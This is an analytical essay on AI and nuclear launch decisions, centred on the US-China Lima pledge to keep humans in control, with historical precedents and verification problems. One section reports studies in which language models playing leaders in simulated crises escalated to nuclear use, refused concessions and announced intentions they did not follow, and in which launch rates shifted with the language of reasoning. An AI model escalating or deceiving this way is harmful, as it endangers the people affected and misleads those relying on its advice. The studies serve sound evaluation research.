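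The cadets' result is still encouraging because it suggests that military training may reduce automation bias. But other differences between the groups could explain some of the gap. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The task also had much lower stakes than deciding whether a country is under nuclear attack.

The most important limitation for nuclear warning is that the main comparison used only the trials in which participants could check the advice by looking at the aircraft. In the harder trials, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so they could not check it. An officer who receives a single probability of attack, without the satellite and radar reports behind it, is much more like the participants in the harder trials.

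The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which people miss a danger because the machine has not warned them. The cadets were more willing to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. That willingness makes sense only if the tests resemble real conditions, which is hard to ensure for nuclear warning.

Far fewer experiments deal with nuclear weapons, and the main one is about threats. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, asked people to consider a hypothetical nuclear threat by Vladimir Putin against NATO. In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, a computer would launch automatically if Russian early warning detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises the finding as evidence that automated threats may be more credible because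 they reduce human control. That finding gives governments a reason to automate, but it does not show whether a person would notice a false warning.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Other experiments have made AI the decision-maker. They are relevant to decision support because a leader might one day ask a language model what to do, although neither the United States nor China is known to use one for nuclear advice. The first well-known studies appeared in 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models play invented countries in a wargame, and most of the models escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis without nuclear options, and found the models could be more aggressive. Those models are long out of date, but the main findings have held up in newer ones.

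Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a much more elaborate simulation in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. It had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game randomly made a few nuclear moves more extreme than intended, and the opponent could not tell that they were accidents.

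At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Claude never chose it and Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game's accident rule escalated a lesser step it had chosen. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

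Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. This matters for nuclear warning, where a leader always faces a deadline. An evaluation that gave a model unlimited time could make it look much safer than it would be with missiles apparently ten minutes away. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so some of the difference may come from their other features.

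The rules also encouraged aggression. On each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory, which stood for strategic advantage, and a large enough lead won the game. A model may therefore have threatened or used nuclear weapons because doing so helped it win. Twenty-one games are too few to estimate rates precisely, and newer models have since replaced all three. Above all, no human took part, so the study cannot show whether a real leader would accept such advice.

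A much larger test produced far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose among doing nothing forceful, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. They chose one of the nuclear options in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all were threats, and each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

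The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to a crisis question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options across its five answers. A president with a few minutes to decide might see only one of those answers and not know that asking again could produce a different one.

The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this may reflect real differences in policy, since a quarter of the answers for China in a smaller follow-up test mentioned its no-first-use pledge. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results cannot show whether experts would be more cautious or more consistent. They also note that a system in use, with its own instructions and documents, might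 behave differently from the basic models they tested.

An AI model's recommendation can change with the language used for the analysis. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models played a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and launching guaranteed victory. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1's launch rate was 53% in English and 13% in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of language.

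Touchent then kept the question in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. The model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Adding the instruction to reason in English had alone raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, so a seemingly harmless change in wording mattered about as much as the language. Touchent did not test Chinese, and the game made retaliation impossible, which removed the main reason for restraint. The study is therefore evidence that these models are unstable, but only weak evidence of what they would recommend in a real crisis.

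Payne's games and the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues produced such different rates of nuclear use that neither rate can serve as an estimate for a military system. In both, a model's advice depended heavily on details that a leader might not notice. To reject bad advice, a leader would first have to recognise it as bad, and none of these studies tested whether people can do that under pressure.

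### How AI could reduce false alarms

There is a good case that AI would make nuclear warning safer. Satellites have recorded decades of sunlight, space launches and missile tests, so software can learn to recognise harmless events even without examples of a real attack. A system trained on these records might have recognised the reflections that caused the 1983 alarm. In the 1980 alarms, an ordinary program without machine learning could have compared the outgoing messages with the sensor reports and shown that no sensor had detected 200 missiles.

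People under stress also make mistakes that a machine would not. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

Crews have also relied on machines that were wrong. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. Neither the Vincennes case nor the Patriot accidents involved nuclear weapons, but together they show that always trusting either the machine or the crew would fail as a rule.

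Fewer false alarms would not necessarily mean fewer mistaken launches. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. As an invented example, suppose an old warning system produces ten serious false alarms in a decade and leaders have a 1% chance of believing each one, so the expected number believed is 0.1. If AI cuts the false alarms to one but its good record raises the chance of belief to 20%, the expected number doubles to 0.2. The AI system would be safer only if the chance of belief stayed below 10%.

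Designers can try to keep that rise small. According to the research that Kahn and colleagues review, the most effective designs make people think critically about a system's output and verify it independently. A warning centre could require officers to record their own reading of the satellite and radar data before they see the software's conclusion, though this would use up some of the time the software saves.

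## Why a pledge that cannot be inspected might hold or fail

Neither Washington nor Beijing can check whether the other's officers read the sensor data for themselves before they see a program's conclusion. Outsiders might also never notice a breach of the Lima statement, but governments still keep many promises of this kind.

### What makes an unenforced promise last

An unenforced promise can last because each side prefers to keep it, whatever the other does. It can also last when both sides are tempted to break it, if each expects the other to notice and retaliate. In that case, a government keeps its promise if:

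*gain from a breach < chance of detection × cost of punishment*

If a government would gain 10 units from a breach and lose 100 if punished, the promise holds only if the chance of detection is above 10%. Punishment often means losing future cooperation, so it deters least when relations have already collapsed, as they would in a war.

Fear of punishment does little to support the Lima statement. A violation is unlikely to be detected, and the penalty would probably be a complaint and some embarrassment. The usual punishment in arms control is to do the same thing in return, which would make little sense here. If China let a machine launch its missiles, the United States would gain almost nothing by copying it, and a second machine could then start a war by mistake. The statement therefore depends mainly on whether leaders want to keep the decision to launch for themselves.

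### When a leader would give up the decision

Suppose a leader is considering a system that retaliates automatically, like Perimeter without its bunker crew. The system helps only if an enemy strike might kill or silence the leadership before anyone can order retaliation. Its price is the risk of an accidental launch. The leader gains from installing it if:

*q × s × V > a × C*

- *q* is the chance, in a given month, that an enemy launches a strike on the leadership;
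- *s* is the chance that this strike kills or cuts off everyone who could order retaliation, but leaves the automatic system and some missiles working;
- *V* is the value the leader places on certain retaliation in that case;
- *a* is the chance, in the same month, that the system launches by mistake;
- *C* is the loss from the nuclear war that this mistake would start.

*V* is probably smaller than *C*, because the country has already suffered a nuclear attack when the system fires for a good reason, whereas a mistaken launch would cause one. The numbers below are invented. The last column divides the left side of the inequality by the right, and the leader gains from automation when this ratio is above 1.

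| Situation | *q* | *s* | *V* ÷ *C* | *a* | Gain ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 |
| War | 1 in 100 | 30% | 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 | 3 |
| War, but officers elsewhere can order retaliation | 1 in 100 | 2% | 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.2 |
| War, with damaged sensors | 1 in 100 | 30% | 0.5 | 1 in 200 | 0.3 |
| War, with a leader who cares less about retaliation | 1 in 100 | 30% | 0.1 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.6 |

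In peacetime, the harm from automation is 20 times the benefit, so a leader would keep the promise even without inspection. War can reverse this, because in the example it makes a strike on the leadership 1,000 times more likely but an accidental launch only 50 times more likely. With the wartime figures, the benefit of automation exceeds the harm once *s* passes 10%.

Giving officers advance authority to retaliate, known as predelegation, removes most of the advantage of automatic launch. A frightened government is therefore more likely to choose predelegation, which the Lima statement permits, than automatic launch. Horowitz (2026) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that fear of fast, AI-driven conventional war could push states towards launch on warning and predelegation. He also concludes that the more confident states are that they could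 retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely they are to use AI dangerously.

The inequality leaves out deterrence. If an enemy knew about the automatic system, it might not attack at all. Suppose this prevented one attack in 20, and each attack would do as much harm as an accidental war. The peacetime ratio would roughly double, but only to 0.1, while the basic wartime ratio would rise to nearly 4. But to deter an enemy, a government would have to tell it about the system, which would openly break the Lima statement. Leaders who trusted an automatic system to retaliate could also wait when a warning was ambiguous, which could prevent some mistaken launches and so make *a* smaller. Some accounts give preventing such launches as one of Perimeter's purposes.

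Leaders act on their estimates of these quantities. In the example with damaged sensors, a leader who still thought an accident had a 1 in 2,000 chance would put the ratio at 3 when it was really 0.3. Horowitz thinks this kind of error is most likely soon after militaries adopt a technology, when people overrate it. He expects users to trust it too little later, and eventually about as much as its reliability warrants.

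The United States has little reason to automate nuclear launches. Chris McGuire, a former State Department nuclear specialist, told ChinaTalk that removing people would add substantial risk for minimal benefit. American planners have prepared extensively for an attack on the leadership, he said, and they expect officers to carry out a president's order. He believes Russia automated because it trusted its personnel less.

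China's incentives are harder to judge. Its larger arsenal makes it more likely that some missiles would survive an attack, but surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order a launch, and Xi has concentrated authority in very few people. Horowitz argues that autocrats may value machines as a substitute for unreliable soldiers, and that Leninist regimes such as China may be especially prone to centralising control in this way. Xi might therefore reject predelegation, the human alternative to automated launch. But Horowitz also notes that leaders dislike limiting their own choices and want to control escalation, so Xi also has a reason to refuse automated launch.

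AI could also threaten the missiles by helping an enemy find submarines and mobile launchers. Automatic retaliation after an attack would be useless if nothing were left to fire, so a state that feared this would have more reason to automate launch on warning instead. Specialists disagree about how soon this could happen. McGuire doubts that navies can count on hiding large submarines even over the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council under Biden, told ChinaTalk that he did not think such a change was near. Horowitz stresses that an attacker would have to track many moving launchers at once and hit them before they moved again.

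### Whether the statement is cheap talk

If leaders have so little reason to automate in peacetime, the Lima statement may be what economists call cheap talk, a statement that requires no sacrifice from speakers and so reveals little about their intentions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that nuclear use will always come down to decisions of politics and war and that AI will therefore not be put in charge of it, which would mean that Biden and Xi gave up something neither of them wanted.

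On the US side, American officials' accounts largely support the sceptics. McGuire recalls suggesting in 2021 that the government rule out AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would do such a thing. Tarun Chhabra, then a technology director at the National Security Council, called keeping autonomous systems away from launch decisions "long-stated U.S. policy", according to Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?*.

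China's behaviour fits the sceptics' account less well. According to the same article, an opinion piece, Beijing quickly and firmly rejected the American initiative at talks in Geneva, and Vaddi says it took Washington a couple of years to obtain a Chinese statement. If the promise had no drawbacks for China, it should have been easier to get. But the drawback may have been diplomatic, since McGuire says China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy. If so, its agreement is much better evidence of Beijing's willingness to discuss the subject than of how it plans to launch its missiles.

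Defenders of the statement can argue that it is useful even though it was easy to make. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can coordinate around an obvious shared reference point, even when they cannot enforce an agreement. The Lima sentence could be such a reference point. Officials can also cite it in arguments at home, because anyone in Beijing who proposed an automatic launch system would have to explain why it did not contradict Xi. This argument is weaker in Washington because Biden has left office.

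The third defence is that the sentence opens the way to further talks. Vaddi would not call it an agreement, but considers it a success that both countries' readouts included the same sentence. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, sees an echo of the sentence in China's September 2026 call for AI to remain under human control, though that call was about AI in general. Before Lima, Rand (2024), in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, warned that overly general talks on AI could undermine consensus on reducing nuclear risks.

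Neither country is known to have an automatic launch system, but sceptics and defenders of the statement both expect that, so it cannot settle the dispute. Defenders would have better evidence if officials cancelled or redesigned a programme because of the statement, if a formal complaint cited it, or if military talks used it to define permitted systems. The sceptics' case would grow stronger if years passed without any of these, or if a government dropped the principle as soon as a useful system conflicted with it. For now, the sceptics have the stronger case about the statement's effects, because there is no public sign that it has changed a weapons programme, and the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks.

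Their argument is also a reason to expect the promise to last in peacetime, because leaders can easily keep a promise that requires no sacrifice. If the defenders are right, the statement would matter most when the benefits and drawbacks of automation were nearly equal and an official's objection could settle the decision.

### Why inspectors would have little to count

Arms control inspectors can count missiles, silos and bombers. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that counting algorithms is much harder, and that discovering everything an algorithm can do is harder still. An automatic launch rule might be a few lines in a large program. Engineers could remove it before an inspection and restore it afterwards, or leave it switched off until a war.

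A thorough inspection would also reveal how each country's leaders communicate with their forces, where the backup command posts are and which failures would cut off communication. An enemy could use this information to plan a strike on the leadership, which would raise *s* and make automation more attractive. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare partly because monitoring good enough to detect cheating may also expose a country to attack.

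Even with full access, inspectors might disagree about whether humans controlled the decision, because AI advice can in effect become the decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* asks what human control means once leaders rely on AI assessments. Inspectors would have to judge how much a leader depended on the advice, and they could not learn that from the code.

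Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful about verifying limits on AI. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has handled successfully. Governments would need secure ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete inspection system that they could expand later. But Baker focuses mainly on AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips. The checks he proposes would not reveal a launch rule, because it could run on an ordinary computer.

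Intelligence agencies might still learn of an automatic system from a defector, an intercepted message or a military exercise, but neither government could rely on this. The European Leadership Network (2025), a group of past and present European leaders, similarly concluded that even if every nuclear-armed state promised to leave the final decision to humans, there would be "no simple way to verify this".

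### A search for measures that both capitals might accept

In November 2026 Perry World House announced a project to find ways of reducing nuclear risk that do not depend on the old model of arms control treaties. The researchers are looking for measures on AI and nuclear weapons that could win support soon, and others that would take longer. They intend to consider what Beijing, as a leading AI power, and different political leaders in Washington might accept, and what other nuclear-armed states think.

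The Perry World House project starts from the poor state of treaty-based arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May, the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, although its chair had cut the draft to the most basic principles. In July, China tested a missile over the Pacific for only the third time. Perry World House doubts that a system built for two superpowers can be adapted to three, and thinks polarised politics in democracies and strongman rule elsewhere could block new treaties or keep governments from carrying them out.

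Interest in AI safety may offer another route, as concern about AI has already produced some modest cooperation on nuclear risks. Perry World House hopes that nuclear diplomacy can "piggyback" on this concern, but it acknowledges that governments would still have to find shared interests, make believable commitments and overcome opposition at home. AI makes this harder because the technology changes quickly, governments want to keep their options open while adopting it, and private companies build much of it.

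Perry World House considers these difficulties real but often overstated. It argues that company involvement can even help, because some commercial standards and testing practices are already public, and an agreement could refer to them without exposing a secret programme. This argument is persuasive for general software testing but less so for missile warning, where the most important test data are likely to be classified.

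The project also says that governments have not yet formally renounced algorithms that launch nuclear weapons by themselves. It evidently does not count the Lima statement as a formal renunciation, which fits Vaddi's reluctance to call it an agreement.

### Six proposals

None of the main proposals for strengthening the statement would let one government inspect the other's launch software. Most are what Lonergan calls confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate.

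**Agreed definitions.** American and Chinese experts have begun clarifying their AI terms in an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that each team compiled its own list so that the other could see exactly what it meant. Governments could do the same for "control" and "decision". This would show which steps each government considers part of a nuclear decision without revealing anything about its equipment. Washington might refuse a definition that restricted AI in early warning, where McGuire expects it to be "hugely beneficial", and Beijing might refuse to describe a procedure for launching on warning.

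The two governments could issue matching unilateral declarations, each publishing its own promise without a treaty or a joint signature. Su and colleagues suggest extending a declaration on human control to all nuclear-armed states. A declaration would show what a government was willing to promise in public, and later changes in wording would be easy to spot. China could adopt the American phrase about "informing and executing" decisions, but in Seoul it declined to endorse a text containing that phrase. The Trump administration might also prefer to promise only that a human will make the final decision, which is what its officials now repeat.

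Su and colleagues also propose principles for testing and regularly reviewing military AI. Experts could compare how they would check whether a warning program mistakes sunlight for a rocket, without showing each other the program. This would show each side how careful the other was. But detailed results would help an attacker fool the software, so both governments would probably withhold them. Washington might also worry about helping China build a better warning system, although fewer Chinese false alarms would make Americans safer too.

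In an internal fail-safe review, independent experts look for ways in which a country's own nuclear systems could allow accidental or unauthorised use. Former US senator Sam Nunn proposed such reviews for all nuclear-armed states in 2020, and a law of December 2021 ordered one in the United States, according to the European Leadership Network's *Global nuclear fail-safe meeting summaries and related documents*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Nunn co-founded, wants new reviews to examine whether AI systems will behave as designed and can be tested adequately. Each country can conduct a review without negotiating with the other, but a secret review reveals nothing to the other side. The Pentagon might refuse to publish its findings, and the Chinese Communist Party might refuse to let independent experts examine the Rocket Force.

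**Notification of incidents.** American and Chinese experts have urged both governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Leaders might have only minutes to work out whether the other government had attacked. Either government could use the incident channel announced in September 2026 to warn the other, but it might refuse to report faults in its nuclear warning systems, because a report would reveal that a system had failed and perhaps how to make it fail again. Horowitz proposes an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Beijing might object that rules for safer encounters would encourage American patrols near China's coast.

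Horowitz suggests that the two countries might agree on human involvement in early warning. They could, for example, require an officer to compare data from separate sensors before an alert reached the leader. This would fill the largest gap in the Lima statement, but a detailed rule would reveal how warnings travel and how long officers take to assess them. The United States could accept the principle without changing its 2022 policy, though it might resist a fixed procedure that slowed a warning. China would have to acknowledge that it was preparing to launch on warning, and might demand limits on American missile defence in return. According to Jiang (2026), Beijing blames the growing danger more on the unilateralism of particular countries than on new technologies.

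An early-warning rule would also be harder to keep than the existing promise, because a leader gains almost nothing from automatic launch in peacetime but benefits from faster warning every day. Each government would therefore always have a reason to cut back the officer's check, and the other would have almost no way of finding out.

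## How earlier pledges fared in peace and in war

American and Chinese leaders have previously made each other promises that neither side could check, including one about nuclear weapons that China still cited 27 years later. None has been tested by a war between the two countries. The best evidence on how such limits fare in war comes from the Second World War, when governments tried to restrict submarine attacks, the bombing of cities and poison gas.

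### Missiles aimed at nobody

On 27 June 1998, President Bill Clinton and President Jiang Zemin announced in Beijing that neither country would target its strategic nuclear weapons at the other. The White House fact sheet *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998) covers the promise in one sentence, alongside topics such as drug enforcement and climate change. The promise is the closest precedent for the Lima statement because the same two governments made a political commitment about nuclear weapons at a summit, without inspections.

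Clinton said the agreement "would completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental nuclear launch, as Diamond reports in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*. China had resisted the idea and wanted the United States to adopt no first use in exchange, but it eventually agreed without that commitment.

The United States and Russia made a similar agreement in 1994, but it changed little inside the missiles. Blair (1997), in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, told Congress that Russian forces had put their missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in the missiles' memory, where a single order from Moscow could restore them in ten seconds. A Russian missile launched by accident would automatically switch back to its main wartime target. American crews could re-aim their missiles just as quickly, although an American missile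 launched by mistake would land in the ocean. Clinton's claim about detargeting was therefore wrong even for American missiles, because detargeting changed where an accidentally launched missile would land but did not prevent the launch.

The promise required little of either country. Ten days after the announcement, a reporter asked whether American forces had to change anything, and the Pentagon's spokesman replied that those forces had not been aimed at any country since 1994. He also conceded that some details might still need working out, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998). China had about 18 long-range missiles, which sat unfuelled in silos with their warheads stored separately. Preparing them for launch took 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anemic Arsenal Clouds China's Nuclear Threat*.

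The wording of the 1998 promise by China and the United States not to target nuclear weapons at each other has lasted well. The two governments reaffirmed it in a joint statement during Barack Obama's visit to Beijing (Beijing Review, 2009). In January 2022 the five permanent members of the Security Council declared that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted at each other or at any other state (White House, *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races*, 2022). *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, still lists the 1998 promise among China's contributions to disarmament.

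But the United States may have broken its promise years before the two presidents reaffirmed it. Global Security Newswire's *China, U.S. Remove Each Other From Nuclear Crosshairs* (2009) cites the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, which said that the Bush administration had decided in 2002 to aim nuclear weapons at China. If so, the breach may have lasted as long as seven years. Future leaders could likewise keep repeating the Lima sentence even if their forces did not comply with it.

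The comparison is weaker on how quickly each promise can be reversed. A promise about targets gives almost no protection once a war starts, because crews can restore the targets in seconds. A crewless version of Perimeter would probably take years to build and test. If both governments keep the Lima promise in peacetime, they may have no such system to turn on in a war, unless engineers have hidden an automatic launch rule in existing software.

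### Commercial hacking before and after 2015

In September 2015, after the United States had threatened sanctions over Chinese hacking of American companies, Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. Outsiders could partly check whether Xi kept this promise. The two leaders also set up two working groups and a hotline, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015*. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments.

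The most-cited measurements came from FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins for its customers. Lawfare reports that FireEye examined 182 break-ins at American targets by 72 Chinese groups since early 2013. The number of break-ins fell steadily before the agreement and then dropped quickly to almost none. The Christian Science Monitor reports a fall from 60 intrusions in February 2013 to a handful by mid-2016, but quotes a specialist who thought the sample too small to show a trend reliably.

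The timing makes it hard to credit the promise with the whole decline. According to FireEye's summary, reposted by Strategic Study India (2016), the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi and Obama met. FireEye linked the decline to Chinese military reforms, public exposure of the hackers and action by the American government. It also found 13 Chinese groups still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. According to Fortune's *Chinese economic cyber espionage* (2016), targets in 2016 included at least two American firms, but FireEye saw no evidence that the intruders had taken data. An Obama administration official was still not ready to say that China was fully complying.

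The hackers may also have become more careful or changed targets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* reports that John Carlin, a US assistant attorney general, found the attacks fewer but more focused. The security company Kaspersky found that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled over the first seven months of 2016.

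MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that Carlin credited American indictments and sanctions for the decline in attacks on American companies, while other specialists offered different theories. Another Lawfare article argues that American exposure of the hacking helped Xi, who was trying to centralise the armed forces and stop people from using state hacking resources without permission. On this account, Xi kept the promise because it strengthened his control over his officers. The same motive would give him a reason to keep to the Lima statement, since a machine that could launch missiles by itself would take a decision away from him.

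In December 2018, during the first Trump administration's trade war with China, the US Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers over a long campaign against technology companies. American officials accused China of breaking its 2015 promise on commercial hacking, which China denied. Commercial theft brings regular profits, so this promise was harder to keep than the Lima statement is in peacetime. It was also easier to assess, because FireEye could count break-ins.

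### The talks China cancelled over Taiwan

Military talks are a looser comparison, because they require officials to keep meeting and do not forbid anything. But they show how China treats cooperation with the United States when the two countries quarrel over Taiwan.

US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. Three days after she arrived, China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). China cancelled talks between Chinese and US theatre commanders, talks on defence policy, and meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two countries' navies and air forces use to discuss dangerous encounters. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, crime and illegal migration.

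The maritime meetings began in 1998, and the same fact sheet announced both the first meeting and the detargeting promise. They were meant to prevent accidents, but China cancelled them when an accident was becoming more likely. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The Pentagon later complained that China's armed forces had "largely denied, cancelled and ignored" regular contacts, according to Fox News' *White House steps up effort to repair China relations*.

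The talks restarted only after Biden and Xi agreed to resume them at a summit in November 2023. The two countries' top officers spoke by video on 21 December, more than 16 months after the cancellation. Breaking Defense's *Important step* (2024) treats that call as the formal end of the freeze. *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* (Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that the defence policy talks that followed in January were the two militaries' first formal in-person meeting in four years.

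American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023 for the first time in nearly five years. Mallory Stewart, who led the American delegation, admitted she had seen little substantive progress. In July 2024 China suspended these talks too, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

China nevertheless accepted the Lima sentence four months later. Its countermeasures in August 2022 also did not include withdrawing the detargeting promise, which it had reaffirmed seven months earlier. Beijing seems to punish Washington by cancelling meetings and visits, which is easy to do and to reverse. A declaration about nuclear weapons has no scheduled meetings to cancel, and renouncing one would alarm other countries.

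This is encouraging for the survival of the Lima sentence but discouraging for the talks that might define it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reports that officers held the annual maritime session in Shanghai in November 2026, reviewed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and agreed on an agenda for 2027. One visit or arms sale could again halt these meetings and work on the crisis memorandum that the two militaries still plan to conclude.

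### Submarines, cities and gas

War strains a promise much more than a diplomatic quarrel does. The rules on submarines, which Germany had accepted, looked the strongest of the three limits in 1939 because they were legally binding and unusually precise. Under a protocol that the main naval powers agreed in London in 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was calm enough and land or another ship was near enough.

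On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia* without warning, against its orders. Hitler briefly tightened the restrictions on submarine attacks. But a submarine had no room for a merchant crew, and surfacing to stop a ship exposed it to attack. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which made obeying the rules more dangerous. Germany gradually relaxed its restrictions and declared in August 1940 that it would sink ships on sight throughout the waters around Britain.

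Germany's enemies also broke the rules. In May 1940 Britain announced that it would sink all vessels on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Partly because of these two decisions, the Nuremberg tribunal did not base its sentence for Karl Dönitz, who had led the German submarine force, on his breaches of submarine law.

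The limit on bombing cities was much less exact. On 1 September 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany agreed, provided their enemies did the same. Germany then bombed Warsaw heavily, but in western Europe both sides held back for some months. British bombers mostly attacked warships and dropped leaflets over Germany.

This restraint broke down in stages. German aircraft destroyed the centre of Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, and the next day the British cabinet authorised attacks on industry in the Ruhr. On 24 August German crews bombed central London, probably because they had lost their way. Britain bombed Berlin the following night, and in September Germany began its sustained attack on London. By 1942 British bomber crews had orders to attack the morale of German civilians. Either side could claim to be aiming at a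 factory or railway yard in a city, and night bombing was so inaccurate that the people being bombed could not tell whether civilians had been hit by accident or on purpose.

The most successful pledge was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas in war, though many governments reserved the right to retaliate with gas. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both had large stocks, and German chemists had developed nerve agents far deadlier than anything used in the First World War. Neither country used gas as a regular weapon on the European battlefield, even when facing invasion or defeat.

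That success was largely limited to battlefields in Europe. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although it had accepted the protocol. Japan used gas repeatedly in China. Nazi Germany murdered vast numbers of people with gas in its extermination camps. There were also isolated incidents in the European fighting, including reports that German troops used poisonous smoke against Soviet fighters in Crimean quarries in 1942.

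### Why two limits failed and one held

In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared these three kinds of warfare to find out why some limits hold. He attributes this to military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs and habits about how to fight. A service organised around a forbidden method will plan for it, buy equipment for it and advise leaders that it works. Leaders who want restraint may still find that their forces are prepared mainly for escalation.

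Each military's preferred way of fighting explains which country was first to abandon restraint. Germany's submarine force saw attacks on merchant shipping as its main purpose, while the British navy saw submarines mainly as support for the battle fleet. Britain's air force had built its identity around bombing an enemy's homeland, while the German air force gave more attention to supporting armies. Neither army was keen on gas, which slowed an advance and burdened the troops using it with masks and protective clothing.

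American submarine warfare fits the explanation less well. The US Navy had trained its submarine crews mainly to attack warships, yet on the first day of the war it ordered them to attack merchant ships. Japan, an island country, could not fight without imported oil and raw materials, so sinking merchant ships was obviously useful, and that seems to have mattered more than the navy's habits.

Military usefulness is therefore a serious rival to culture as an explanation. Submarines could achieve far more by breaking the 1936 rules, while gas offered uncertain benefits against troops with masks. But usefulness and culture are hard to separate, because an army that dislikes gas will not train with it, which makes gas less useful to that army. Britain's 1940 plans to use gas on the beaches against a German invasion are slight evidence that British officers might have set aside their dislike of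 gas if they had needed it badly enough.

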